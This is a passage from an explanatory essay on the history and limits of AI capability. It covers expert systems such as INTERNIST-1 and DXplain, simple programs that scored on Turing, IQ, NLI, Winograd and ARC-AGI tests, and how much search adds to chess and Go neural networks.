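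Miller (2010), in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*, says that each disease profile typically took two to four weeks of full-time work, including reading 50 to 250 journal articles. He estimates that building and maintaining the knowledge base eventually took about 50 person-years. Like the chess networks, the system needed little reasoning at the time of use because much of the work had been done beforehand, in this case by people reading the literature.

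Builders also had to keep updating the rules. Miller estimates that the known findings for a typical disease change by only 1% to 3% a year, but recommended drugs change much faster, which would have made a version of MYCIN covering all of medicine very hard to maintain. Computer parts change even faster. By 1987 XCON had about 6,200 rules, up from roughly 750 when it entered service, and about half of them changed every year.

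These programs also relied on people to gather the facts. An INTERNIST-1 consultation took 60 to 90 minutes of a doctor's time, much of it spent translating the case into the program's vocabulary and typing it in. That was in addition to examining the patient, which the program couldn't do. MYCIN's test also started from summaries that people had prepared. If we count the whole job, as with the taxi dispatcher, these programs matched specialists on a part that may take a good doctor only a few minutes.

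Miller came to think it was a mistake to treat the program as a "Greek Oracle" that takes in a case and gives an answer. Few doctors lose all their diagnostic ability in a difficult case, and they more often want to know something specific, such as which diseases resemble gout or what else to check in a patient with diabetes. He and his colleagues turned the same knowledge into Quick Medical Reference, a set of tools that could answer such questions within seconds or minutes on an office computer. MYCIN never entered routine use, and Yu and colleagues had earlier listed doctors' acceptance, cost and legal responsibility as open questions.

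### Rules without reasons

Expert systems also tended to fail abruptly at the limits of what their rules covered, a weakness known as brittleness. Kirsh concludes from the first generation of these programs that an agent can't respond flexibly when none of its rules applies, or when one applies and fails, unless it understands why the rules work. A radio repairman, for example, begins with standard adjustments. If they don't help, he thinks about how a radio works and what could be causing the fault. A program with only the list of adjustments has to stop or try something at random.

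Clancey gave the example of a MYCIN rule against giving tetracycline to young children. The drug can permanently stain developing teeth, but the rule didn't include this reason. A doctor who knows the reason could decide that stained teeth are better than death if no other drug would work, but the program had no basis for making that exception.

Pople first tried the obvious remedy, which is to give the program the reasons as well. His original version of INTERNIST reasoned from the causes of disease. According to Miller, the team abandoned it after a year because its running time grew exponentially with the number of findings. If a patient had two unrelated diseases, the program could search indefinitely for a single explanation. The team replaced it with the point-scoring version because that was practical. Kirsh is right about what rules lack, but in this case adding the deeper knowledge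 made the search too long for the computer to finish.

Douglas Lenat thought that expert systems needed far more ordinary knowledge. He liked to point out that a medical program might diagnose a rusty old car with measles. In 1984 he began Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand, including that people stay dead after dying and that cars can't catch diseases. In 1986 he estimated that the project would take about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years.

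By the time Lenat died in 2023, Cyc held tens of millions of statements and had taken about 2,000 person-years of work. Its reasoning system had also become complex, because a general method was too slow on so much knowledge and the team had added more than a thousand special-purpose methods. Some businesses and government agencies used Cyc, but there is little independent evidence that it ever acquired the general common sense Lenat wanted, and outsiders could examine only parts of it. Cyc is therefore a poor test of whether common sense can be written down, though it is a good indication of how much work the attempt takes.

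### Did expert systems fail?

The market for expert systems collapsed in the late 1980s, and many people have considered them a failure since. Others argue that the method succeeded so well that people stopped calling it artificial intelligence. Tax programs apply thousands of rules written by specialists, and hospital software warns doctors when two drugs interact badly. Banks use rules to screen loan applications, and manufacturers still use descendants of XCON to check orders.

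This reading is largely right about the technique, but it applies only to certain kinds of work. In all these examples, the facts arrive as data, the number of relevant facts is limited, and an organisation has good reason to pay for updates. XCON received a list of parts, whereas INTERNIST-1 needed someone to interview and examine the patient and decide which findings to enter.

### Against language models

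Some old diagnostic programs are still running. *Performance of four computer based diagnostic systems* compared four of them, including Quick Medical Reference and DXplain, on 105 difficult cases prepared by ten experts. The programs listed the correct diagnosis in 52% to 71% of cases, and none was best on every measure.

DXplain, which Massachusetts General Hospital has developed since the 1980s, now has profiles of more than 2,680 diseases. *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* (Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues, 2025) compared it with ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 on 36 difficult cases. The cases were more than 20 years old but apparently unpublished, so they were unlikely to be in the language models' training data. Each program produced a ranked list of 25 possible diagnoses.

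| Correct diagnosis appeared | DXplain | ChatGPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere on the list, without laboratory results | 56% | 42% | 39% |
| Anywhere on the list, with laboratory results | 72% | 64% | 58% |
| In the top five, with laboratory results | 39% | 36% | 22% |

The hospital group Mass General Brigham titled its press release *Traditional Diagnostic Decision Support Systems Outperform Generative AI*, which is a stronger claim than these numbers justify. When laboratory results were included, DXplain led ChatGPT-4 by three cases out of 36, and none of the differences was statistically significant. DXplain's knowledge base also happened to include all 36 diseases, and its developers ran the study. Still, the result is respectable for a program whose basic design is about 40 years old.

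The programs differed more in how much human work they required. The language models received the cases as written. For DXplain, three doctors read each case and marked the findings, and two of the researchers translated these into its vocabulary. The doctors also selected the findings that mattered for the diagnosis, but all three agreed on only about 20% of the findings that at least one of them chose. Once laboratory results were included, DXplain did slightly better with every finding than with only the selected ones, so the selection may not have been necessary.

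DXplain's failures resembled those of INTERNIST-1. One disease profile lacked a relevant laboratory finding. Another gave too much weight to the patient's three weeks of pain as evidence against a torn aorta. In cases with only vague symptoms, the program favoured common diseases over the rare one that the patient had. The language models had different weaknesses. Counting every way the researchers entered the cases, DXplain found 27 of the 36 diagnoses, and at least one of the language models found six of the nine it missed.

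The language models in this study date from early 2024, so it doesn't show how DXplain would compare with current ones. A 2026 study by Arya Rao and colleagues tested newer models but no rule-based program. *LLMs Fall Short on Clinical Reasoning Tasks* reports that they gave 21 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus, 29 standard cases that unfolded in stages. According to HealthDay's *Large Language Models Perform Poorly for Differential Diagnosis* (2026), the models were very accurate on the final diagnosis but weaker at listing the possibilities beforehand. DXplain is designed to produce such lists, but only a test on the same cases could show whether it would do better.

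Feldman and colleagues favor combining DXplain with a language model. DXplain gives the same answer every time and can show which findings support it, while a language model can read a doctor's notes. Their preliminary work suggests that a language model can reliably pick out the findings and translate them into DXplain's vocabulary. That would remove much of the typing that made INTERNIST-1 impractical, but someone would still have to examine the patient.

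## Which tests of intelligence have simple programs passed?

Nobody took MYCIN's skill with meningitis as a sign that it could do anything else. But people have proposed conversation, IQ questions, reading and abstract puzzles as tests of broader ability, because a person who does well at them can usually do much more. Fairly simple programs have had some success at all four. Either those programs had the broader ability, or their success didn't require it.

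### Conversation by template

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a game to replace the question of whether machines can think. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, each trying to seem human, and must decide which is the person. Turing expected the questions to cover almost anything, including arithmetic and chess, so doing well would seem to require many abilities.

Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT described his program ELIZA in 1966. Its best-known script imitates a psychotherapist, who can answer a remark with a question and needn't know anything about the subject. The program handles each message roughly as follows:

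1. It looks for keywords and picks the one with the highest rank.
2. It swaps "I" with "you" and "my" with "your".
3. It matches the sentence to a pattern that belongs to the keyword and splits the sentence into pieces.
4. It puts one of the pieces into a ready-made reply.
5. If it finds no keyword, it uses a stock phrase such as "Please go on" or returns to an earlier remark.

Suppose a user types "I remember my old school." ELIZA ranks the keyword "remember" above "my", so it responds to "remember". It swaps the pronouns to get "you remember your old school", then puts whatever follows "you remember" into its reply, "Do you often think of your old school?" If the user then types "My brother sold the house", ELIZA finds "brother" in a list of family words and answers, "Tell me more about your family." It also stores the remark. When the user later types "It rained on Tuesday", which contains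 no keyword, ELIZA may reply, "Earlier you said your brother sold the house." This reply seems attentive, but the program has no information about brothers or houses.

ELIZA still does surprisingly well in modern experiments. Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, ran a public online Turing test in which each interrogator talked to one partner for up to five minutes. Interrogators judged ELIZA human in 22% of its games, compared with 20% for the language model GPT-3.5 with its best instructions, 6% to 50% for GPT-4 depending on its instructions, and 66% for real people. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), the rates were 54% for GPT-4, 22% for ELIZA and 67% for people.

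### When language models passed

Turing's own version is harder for the machine because the interrogator can compare the machine directly with a person. Jones and Bergen used this version in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). Their first results came out in 2025. The table shows how often interrogators judged the machine to be the human. "Persona" means the researchers told the model to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

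| Machine | Five-minute games | Fifteen-minute games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | not tested |

A machine that nobody could tell from a person would win half its games, so all three models with a persona passed.

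ELIZA's 23% is about what we would expect if interrogators guessed at random in 46% of its games and chose correctly in the rest. But some interrogators chose ELIZA because they thought an AI system would not be so rude or sarcastic. Its evasive replies are unlike those of a helpful modern assistant, which probably gives it an advantage it couldn't have had in 1966. Among the paid online participants, 73% identified the human correctly when the other partner was ELIZA. Turing had predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes, so a keyword program from 1966 nearly fulfilled his prediction.

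Interrogators would pick an indistinguishable machine as the human half the time. They picked GPT-4.5 more often than that, which means that it fitted their idea of a person better than the real people did. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Some judged a partner to be human because it didn't know something, and these verdicts were among the most accurate. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness.

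Jones and Bergen argue that simple tricks can't fully explain the result, because the machine has to seem more human than a real person in every game it wins. But if interrogators decide mainly by style, a model carefully instructed in style can beat a person without such coaching. A better reason to credit the models is that ELIZA, which relies only on such tricks, failed against the same interrogators. Keeping up a plausible conversation for 15 minutes takes much more than templates, though it may not take the reasoning that Turing had in mind.

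*A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) disputes that any model has passed the Turing test. In a laboratory in New Zealand, with no time limit, interrogators correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 games. The researchers also ran Turing's comparison game, in which a man pretends to be a woman, and interrogators were right in only 16 of 37 games. By that standard, a machine would need to fool people about 57% of the time to pass.

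The researchers' own data give little support to their suspicion that short time limits explain the earlier successes. The length of a game didn't predict whether the interrogator was right, and their games against the computer lasted 14 minutes on average, slightly less than the longer games in which GPT-5 and LLaMa passed. The choice of model and instructions seems a more likely explanation. GPT-4-Turbo is older than GPT-4.5, and the researchers told it to answer in formal language. GPT-4o without a persona also did badly in San Diego.

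### A student's program takes IQ tests

A simple program has also scored close to the human average on IQ tests, which seem less open to this kind of trick because every question has a right answer. The program, described in *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003), had about 960 lines and was an undergraduate project that took a quarter of a semester's work.

The program uses keywords to identify the type of question, much as ELIZA does, and then applies a method for that type. For example, if the question contains "next" or "number" and "sequence", it checks the numbers against a list of common patterns, including adding a fixed amount, multiplying by a fixed amount, squares, cubes, and adding the previous two numbers. It also tries combinations of these patterns. In 3, 5, 9, 17, 33, each number is one less than twice the previous number, so the next is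 65. In 0, 1, 3, 6, 11, 19, each number is two more than the sum of the previous two, so the next is 32.

For word puzzles, the program uses a list of 25,143 words. Given "wi..nt", it tries pairs of letters until it finds one that completes the first word and starts the second, such as "se" for "wise" and "sent". It needs no information about what the words mean.

| Test | Program's score |
|---|---|
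| Eight tests by the psychologist Hans Eysenck | 95 to 112.5, average 105.5 |
| A.C.E. I.Q. Test | 108 |
| Testedich.de | 84 |
| I.Q. test from Norway | 60 |
| I.Q. Test Labs | 59 |

The average over all 12 tests was 96, but it depends heavily on the eight written by Eysenck. If we count those eight as one test, the average falls to 83. The program did well on tests with many number and letter puzzles and badly on those that required general knowledge or an understanding of language.

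The program also had help from a person, who retyped most of the questions into a form it could read, so that "wi..nt" became "2-wi-nt". It had no method for picture questions, finding the odd one out, or working out directions and comparisons. For picture questions and others that nobody could enter, Sanghi and Dowe gave it the average score from random guessing, such as a fifth of a mark for a question with five options. This is a fair way to estimate a guesser's score, but some of the program's IQ therefore came from questions that were never entered.

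### Whose average?

Suppose a person and this program both score 105 on one of Eysenck's tests. We would expect the person to follow spoken directions, spot the odd word in a list and understand a simple picture, because people who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others. We can therefore use a person's score on a short test to learn about abilities the test doesn't examine. The program's abilities aren't connected in this way, and it can't do any of those three things.

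According to MIT Technology Review (2015), the program ConceptNet, a large store of common-sense statements, scored about the same overall as a four-year-old on an IQ test. It did well on vocabulary and on how things are alike, but very badly on "why" questions that most small children can answer. The article explains that a number of correct answers means little without other people's results to compare it with. Test designers have to collect these results separately for each age group, since adults' results are no use for judging a ten-year-old.

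*IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) argues that no comparable database for machines could exist. People resemble one another enough to form a population with an average, but programmers can make a machine behave in almost any way. Someone could write a program that fails every easy question and answers every hard one. The questions people need most intelligence for also aren't necessarily the hardest to automate. Number series are among the best indicators of general intelligence in people, yet the student's program handled them easily. Reading distorted letters, which people do without thinking, was hard for machines for years.

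Douglas Detterman, then editor of the journal *Intelligence*, disagreed. In 2011 he challenged computer scientists to put their systems through a new set of IQ tests. At the first level, programmers could know the types of question beforehand, but he would count a system as truly intelligent only if it passed without this knowledge. Hiding the types of question deals with much of the problem, because it makes a list of prepared methods less useful.

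Dowe and Hernández-Orallo reply that the organisers would have to keep choosing questions that current programs fail, and replace them in a year or two when the programs improve. They compare this to the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors, which designers have to replace when programs learn to solve them. Such puzzles show whether a visitor is a person, which isn't the same as measuring intelligence.

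Later programs have scored much higher. The technology site Gizmag reported an IQ of 150 for a program by Claes Strannegård's group in Gothenburg that solved number series and picture puzzles. That score would be very unusual for a person, but the program was built for those two kinds of puzzle, so its score measures only its skill at them.

### Answering without reading the question

A different weakness of some tests of language understanding is that the answers contain clues. In one common test, a program reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. "A man is playing a guitar on stage" implies "A man is playing an instrument" and contradicts "The man is asleep." The correct answer depends on how the two sentences are related, so a program that sees only the second one should do no better than chance.

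In 2018 Suchin Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier, which mainly used words and short phrases, on only the second sentence of each pair. It chose the right label for 67% of the pairs in SNLI, a widely used collection. Always choosing the most common label would have been right for 34%. On MultiNLI, a more varied collection, the classifier was right for over 50%.

The clues came from shortcuts people had taken when writing the sentences. To build SNLI, researchers had shown paid workers the caption of a photograph and asked them to write one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For a false sentence, the workers often used "nobody" or said that someone was sleeping. For a true one, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "guitar" with "instrument" or "beach" with "outdoors". For one that might be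 true, they added a detail or a purpose that the caption didn't mention.

More complex programs that read both sentences seem to have used the same clues. When Gururangan's team tested one of the best programs of the time on only the pairs that their classifier had got wrong, its accuracy fell from about 86% to about 73%. That is still far above chance, so the program had learned something about how the sentences were related, though less than its original score suggested.

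The classifier's result shows that this collection was a poor test of understanding, but it shows almost nothing about how hard it is to understand a sentence. The result is also a useful baseline, since a program that reads both sentences should have to beat 67% before anyone credits it with comparing them.

### The trophy and the suitcase

The computer scientist Hector Levesque and his colleagues proposed Winograd schemas as an alternative to the Turing test, meant to contain no such clues. In a typical schema, a program reads "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big" and has to say what "it" refers to. Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. Because the two sentences are otherwise identical, the designers hoped that a program could succeed only if it knew something about trophies, suitcases and size.

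But some of the sentences contained clues after all. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house during a storm, and the owner has to get "it" repaired. People often write about repairing roofs and rarely about repairing trees, so a program can find the answer by counting which words occur together. Paul Trichelair and colleagues found this kind of clue in 37 of the 273 sentences in the standard set. Guessing would get 50% right, and a group of language models from 2018 got 84% of those 37 right but only 61% of the rest.

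In 2019 a team led by Keisuke Sakaguchi reported a language model that got 90% of the 273 sentences right. Those 37 sentences can't account for this score, because even if the model got all of them right, it must also have got about 89% of the others right. The team had trained it on tens of thousands of similar sentences, so it may have learned subtler associations that people wouldn't notice, some of the facts about objects that the test was supposed to require, or both. We can't tell which from the score. Several of the test's designers later agreed that programs had defeated it without showing general common sense.

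### Coloured grids

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, thought any test of a fixed skill would have this problem, because programmers can give a system enough knowledge or practice to do well at one task without making it better at others. In 2019 he proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns something new, and published a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, for this purpose.

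Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with yellow, or to move each object down until it hits something. The solver is given a new first grid and must produce the matching second grid exactly. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising answers doesn't help.

Johan Sokrates Wind won a public competition on these puzzles in 2020 by solving about 20% of a hidden set. His program had roughly 140 operations for changing a grid, such as cropping it, reflecting it or picking out the largest object. It tried short sequences of these operations, kept those that worked on the example pairs and applied the best ones to the new grid. The method is simple to describe, but like the exhaustive chess searcher, it deliberates a great deal, because it tests a huge number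 of alternatives for each answer.

Together, the entries to that competition solved 49% of the hidden puzzles, mostly by some form of brute-force search. This revealed a weakness in the test, since about half the puzzles had rules short enough to find by trying combinations of operations that people had chosen in advance.

Two very small neural networks did well on ARC-AGI-1 in 2025. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model had 27 million parameters. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model had 7 million and scored 45%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far larger language model that reasons in writing, scored 37%.

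The tiny network begins with a draft answer and a set of working numbers. It updates the working numbers several times, uses them to revise the draft, and repeats this for up to 16 rounds. Reusing the same network gives it many steps of computation with few parameters. Repeatedly revising a draft is closer to deliberation than to answering in one pass, although the network writes no reasoning in words.

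Much of the network's success came from training on the example pairs from the test puzzles themselves, along with many rotated and recoloured copies. The rules allow this because the examples are part of the question, but the trained network can do only puzzles of this kind. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, examined the 27-million-parameter network and found that an ordinary transformer of the same size did almost as well in the same set-up. The repeated revision and the training on variants of the puzzles mattered more than the network's special design.

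### New puzzles, new scores

The foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. Its designers removed puzzles that brute-force search could solve and added ones with several interacting rules or a rule that changes with context. They also checked that at least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts. Wind's program got less than 2% on the new test, and the tiny network got 8%.

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaced the grids with small video games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score also depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people, which penalises a program that tries everything. A small network that learned which actions changed the screen won a competition during a 2025 preview, with a score of 12.6%.

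| Test | Small or simple program | Language model that reasons at length |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 20% (program search, 2020), 45% (tiny network, 2025) | 98% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | under 2% (program search), 8% (tiny network) | 85% (Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 12.6% (small network, on preview games only) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

Some of these results come from public puzzles and others from hidden ones, so small differences between scores mean little, though the large ones are clear. All the high scores came from language models that write out long reasoning before they answer or act, whereas GPT-4o, answering directly, got about 5% on ARC-AGI-1.

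The ARC-AGI-3 result also depends on the software that passes the model information about the game and manages its memory. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the software the foundation uses for every company's models, and 99.9% with software that includes memory features designed by OpenAI. When the test was released six months earlier, the best model scored about 0.5%. The foundation doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence.

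### The AI effect

Pamela McCorduck, a historian of artificial intelligence, wrote that whenever somebody got a computer to do something clever, critics said that it wasn't thinking. The computer scientist Larry Tesler said that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. People call this the AI effect. On this view, critics keep changing the definition of intelligence so that machines never meet it. Playing chess well, for example, counted as a sign of intelligence until computers could do it.

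Others reply that we learned something about the test from each success. Before anyone built a chess program, the only chess players we could study were people, and a person who plays good chess can also hold a conversation and plan a holiday. It was therefore reasonable to think that these abilities depended on one another. The program showed that a system could play chess without the other abilities. Changing our minds after that is a sensible response to evidence, even if it looks like moving the goalposts.

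We can partly settle the dispute by asking whether a program can also do the closely related things that a person with the same score could do. Almost none of the simple programs in this section can, so the second side is right about them. The IQ program scored 112.5 on one test and 59 on another. The sentence classifier would give the same answer whatever the first sentence said. The search program lost almost all its success when the puzzles needed longer rules.

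The first side has a stronger case for recent language models, because the same kind of model can chat like a person, solve Winograd schemas and do grid puzzles. That makes a separate shortcut for each test a less convincing explanation. Some critics also objected to the Turing test only after machines began to pass it. It would be unfair to say this of the philosophers who were already arguing decades ago that the judges were too easy to fool.

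If designers always replace a test once machines pass it, machines will always be failing the latest test, however capable they become. Chollet accepts this and defines machines as having general intelligence once people can no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for machines. On that view, how long each new test lasts is some evidence of how close machines are to general intelligence. A language model first passed 75% on ARC-AGI-1 after about five years, and on ARC-AGI-2 after about 11 months. ARC-AGI-3 was six months old when Astra reached 62.7%.

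## How well can a neural network play chess and Go without search?

Chess stopped being seen as a test of intelligence after programs succeeded at it by examining huge numbers of positions, which was easy to dismiss as brute force. Several neural networks now play chess and Go well without explicit search, choosing each move in one forward pass or in one pass per legal move. Many of them can also play with search, so we can measure how much it helps to look ahead when choosing a move.

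### What a rating means

Chess players usually measure strength with Elo ratings, which the physicist Arpad Elo designed to predict results. If a player's rating is *D* points above the opponent's, the expected score per game is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 100 points predicts a score of 64%, 200 points predicts 76%, and 400 points predicts 91%. A player who does better than predicted gains points. With a common step size of 20, someone rated 1500 who beats someone rated 1700 gains 15 points, because the formula expected a score of only 0.24.

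The formula uses only the difference between two ratings. Adding 500 points to everyone's rating would change no prediction, so a rating means little outside the pool of players who produced it. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) gives Stockfish, a chess engine that uses search, a rating of 3652 on one list of engines. In a tournament Google DeepMind ran, Stockfish 16 got 2935. Its thinking time may account for part of the gap, but the two scales also start from different points, and we can't tell from the two ratings how much each contributes.

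### Moving the search into training

DeepMind's tournament was part of an experiment in which Ruoss and colleagues trained networks to imitate Stockfish. They built the largest one as follows:

1. They took 10 million games that people had played on the website Lichess and extracted about 530 million positions.
2. For every legal move in every position, Stockfish searched for 0.05 seconds and estimated the chance of winning after that move. This produced about 15 billion move values.
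3. They trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict these values. It takes in a position and one move, and outputs a probability for each of 128 ranges of winning chance.
4. To score each legal move, the program averages these probabilities. If the network gives 60% to a winning chance of about 70%, and 40% to a winning chance of about 50%, the move scores 62%. The highest score decides the move.

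The network solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, where a puzzle counted as solved only if every move was right. It can't have done this from memory, because only about 1.3% of the puzzles' positions were in its training data. A smaller network, with 9 million parameters, solved 88.9% of the puzzles and finished 274 rating points lower in the tournament.

These results don't show that strong chess can do without search, because Stockfish searched 15 billion times to label the training data before the network played its first game. The network is also weaker than Stockfish. Its tournament rating was 2299, compared with 2711 for Stockfish at the same 0.05 seconds per move used for labelling. The rating formula predicts that the network would score about 9% against Stockfish. Goldberg's formulas beat the psychologists they copied because the psychologists were inconsistent, but a search engine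 probably has much less inconsistency for a copy to remove.

Stockfish also helped during play. In an overwhelmingly good position, many moves fall into the highest range of winning chance, and the network keeps no record of its previous plan. It might start a five-move checkmate, switch to a different one, and end up letting the opponent escape. The household robot that kept opening and closing the same drawer had a similar problem. To reduce these failures, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves whenever the network and Stockfish both rated all five above 99%.

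### Is it a grandmaster?

The network reached a rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues called grandmaster level. It earned that rating in online blitz, in which each player has only a few minutes for the whole game. The world chess federation gives the grandmaster title to players who reach 2500 in slower games played in person and meet some other conditions, so the two ratings are not directly comparable.

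Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the word "grandmaster" because, they point out, online ratings run well above over-the-board ratings and nobody has tested any of these networks at classical time controls, which give players hours rather than minutes. Apart from online games, the only published games they found were a five-game exhibition against a player rated 2100. The networks would probably do worse against people in slower games, because a person can use the extra time to look ahead, while a network does the same computation however long the clock runs.

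Against other programs on Lichess, the network managed only 2299, which Ruoss and colleagues also used to fix the scale of their tournament. They suggest three reasons for the gap of nearly 600 points:

- People often resign lost positions, which spares the network from having to finish the game, but programs play on.
- People and programs on Lichess seldom play each other, so their ratings may not be on the same scale.
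- The network makes occasional tactical mistakes, and programs may punish these more reliably than people do.

Nobody knows how much each contributes. The evidence supports the claim that the network beats very strong players at fast online chess, even though it never examines its opponent's possible replies.

### Better at puzzles, worse at chess

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project, has trained networks that play even better in a single pass. The program plays itself, using a search to choose each move, and trains the network to predict which moves the search will explore most. Miłosz and colleagues tested whether such a network would improve if it practised playing without search. They had it play itself for 2,000 short rounds of training, picking each move in one pass. They rewarded it for winning and penalised it for dropping moves that the original network had rated as promising.

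Its accuracy on 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, but its playing strength barely changed, rising by about 12 rating points, give or take 8. The training mostly fixed near misses. The winning move was the original network's second choice in about 70% of the positions it got wrong, and the new version corrected 29% of these. It corrected none of the 390 positions in which the original had given the winning move a probability below 5%.

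The researchers also trained a version on puzzle solutions alone. This version was by far the best at puzzles, solving 96.8%, but it lost about 260 rating points. In 1,000 games against the original network, it won 169, drew 101 and lost 730, so a network can get better at puzzles while getting worse at chess. Miłosz and colleagues attribute the weaker play to differences between the puzzles and the positions that the network reaches in its own games. A puzzle always contains a strong move, but most positions in a game don't, and a network trained only on puzzles may play as though every position did.

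A single pass through the original network also becomes less reliable as checkmates get longer. The network found 99.9% of checkmates in one move, 92.6% of those in three and 58.0% of those in five. Some of this drop would occur even if accuracy per move stayed the same, because a longer checkmate requires more correct moves in a row.

### What search adds

A network of this kind has two outputs, a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A program can use them in three ways. It can play the most probable move, which takes one pass through the network. It can run the network on the position after each legal move and choose the move with the best estimate, which takes about 30 passes. Or it can use both outputs to guide a search.

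The usual method is Monte Carlo tree search. In each simulation, the program follows promising moves until it reaches a position it hasn't examined. It runs the network on that position and uses the result to update its estimate of every move that led there. After a set number of simulations, it plays the move it has explored most. Ruoss and colleagues included both Leela and AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier program, in their tournament, so these ratings all come from one pool.

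| Program | Most probable move | Best resulting position | 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Search added 693 Elo points to AlphaZero and 566 to Leela, compared with playing the move each network rated most probable. Under the Elo formula, Leela with search would score about 96% against the same network without it. But a better network can make up for a lot of search. When Leela's network chose moves by comparing the positions one move ahead, it came within about 50 points of AlphaZero with 400 simulations.

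DeepMind's imitator of Stockfish may not count as playing without search, because it scores every legal move before choosing, which *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2025) classifies as a search one move deep. But in the table, Leela's network reached 2292 without explicitly comparing moves, almost the same as the imitator's 2299, so this level of play doesn't depend on scoring the moves one by one.

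The gap was even larger in Go. David Silver and colleagues reported in 2017 that DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 when its network picked moves alone. At 2,130 points lower, the network alone would lose practically every game against the full system. But it was rated less than 100 points below the version of AlphaGo that used search to beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in 2015.

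We can't conclude from these numbers that search matters more in Go than in chess. The ratings come from different pools, and AlphaGo Zero had five seconds per move on specialised hardware, which allows far more than 400 simulations. Draws are also much more common between strong players in chess than in Go, which keeps chess ratings closer together.

Search helps much less if the network guiding it is poor. Ye and colleagues trained small chess networks on far less data. With 10,000 training games, 100 search simulations raised the network's rating from 1075 to 1186. With 100,000 games, they raised it only from 1467 to 1469. When a network evaluates positions badly, looking ahead mostly gives it more positions to misjudge. Conversely, a network from the first AlphaGo project that chose its moves in one pass won 85% of its games against Pachi, an older Go program that ran 100,000 simulations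 per move.

Ye and colleagues then trained a network of the same small size to predict how the game might continue. It drafts its next move, the resulting position, the opponent's reply and so on, then revises the whole draft 20 times before playing the first move. Trained on 100,000 games, it reached a rating of 1995, more than 500 points above the version with tree search. Predicting the future helped only when the network predicted positions as well as moves, and predicting moves alone made it worse than a network that predicted no future. The network builds no tree, but repeatedly revising a predicted line of play is a form of deliberation.

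### Future moves inside the network

A network that runs only once might also work out future moves within its layers. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues looked for signs of this in a 15-layer Leela network. The network keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares and updates every list at each layer, which makes it easier to see what information is stored where.

They used puzzles with one clearly best line, and numbered the moves so that the player makes the first, the opponent replies with the second, and the player makes the third. Then they tried three things:

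1. They changed the board slightly so that the first move was no longer right, and copied the resulting numbers for one square at a time into the network's computation on the original board. Copying the numbers for the square where the third move would end had an unusually large effect on the probability of the correct first move.
2. They found a component that carries information from that square back to the square where the first move ends. Cutting this one connection often did more damage than cutting all of that component's other 4,095 connections together.
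3. They trained small classifiers to read the third move from the network's internal numbers.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) repeated the last step, and the classifiers were right for up to 90% of the puzzles the network solved. The second step matters most because a network can contain information that doesn't affect its output, and cutting the connection shows that this information did affect it.

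*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found signs of moves even further ahead, the fifth and seventh (the player's third and fourth), though the signs of the seventh were faint. Cruz also studied 609 puzzles in which the network was split almost evenly between two good lines. Disrupting the numbers for the third move of one line often made the network more likely to start the other, as we would expect if it compared the two.

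Jenner and colleagues learned little about ordinary moves, because they chose puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one found hard, where look-ahead was most likely. Cruz also found no direct effect from the squares of the opponent's replies, although his classifiers could partly identify those squares. A chess search has to take replies into account, so either the network does this in a form that his method missed, or it does something looser than search. Cruz says he can't tell whether the network is planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching.

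### Solutions that the final layers override

Sandmann and colleagues bypassed the later layers of the same network to read out the move it would choose after each layer. Play improved from layer to layer, slowly in the middle and quickly at the end. But in thousands of puzzles, the network ranked the correct move first after a middle layer and no longer did so after the last.

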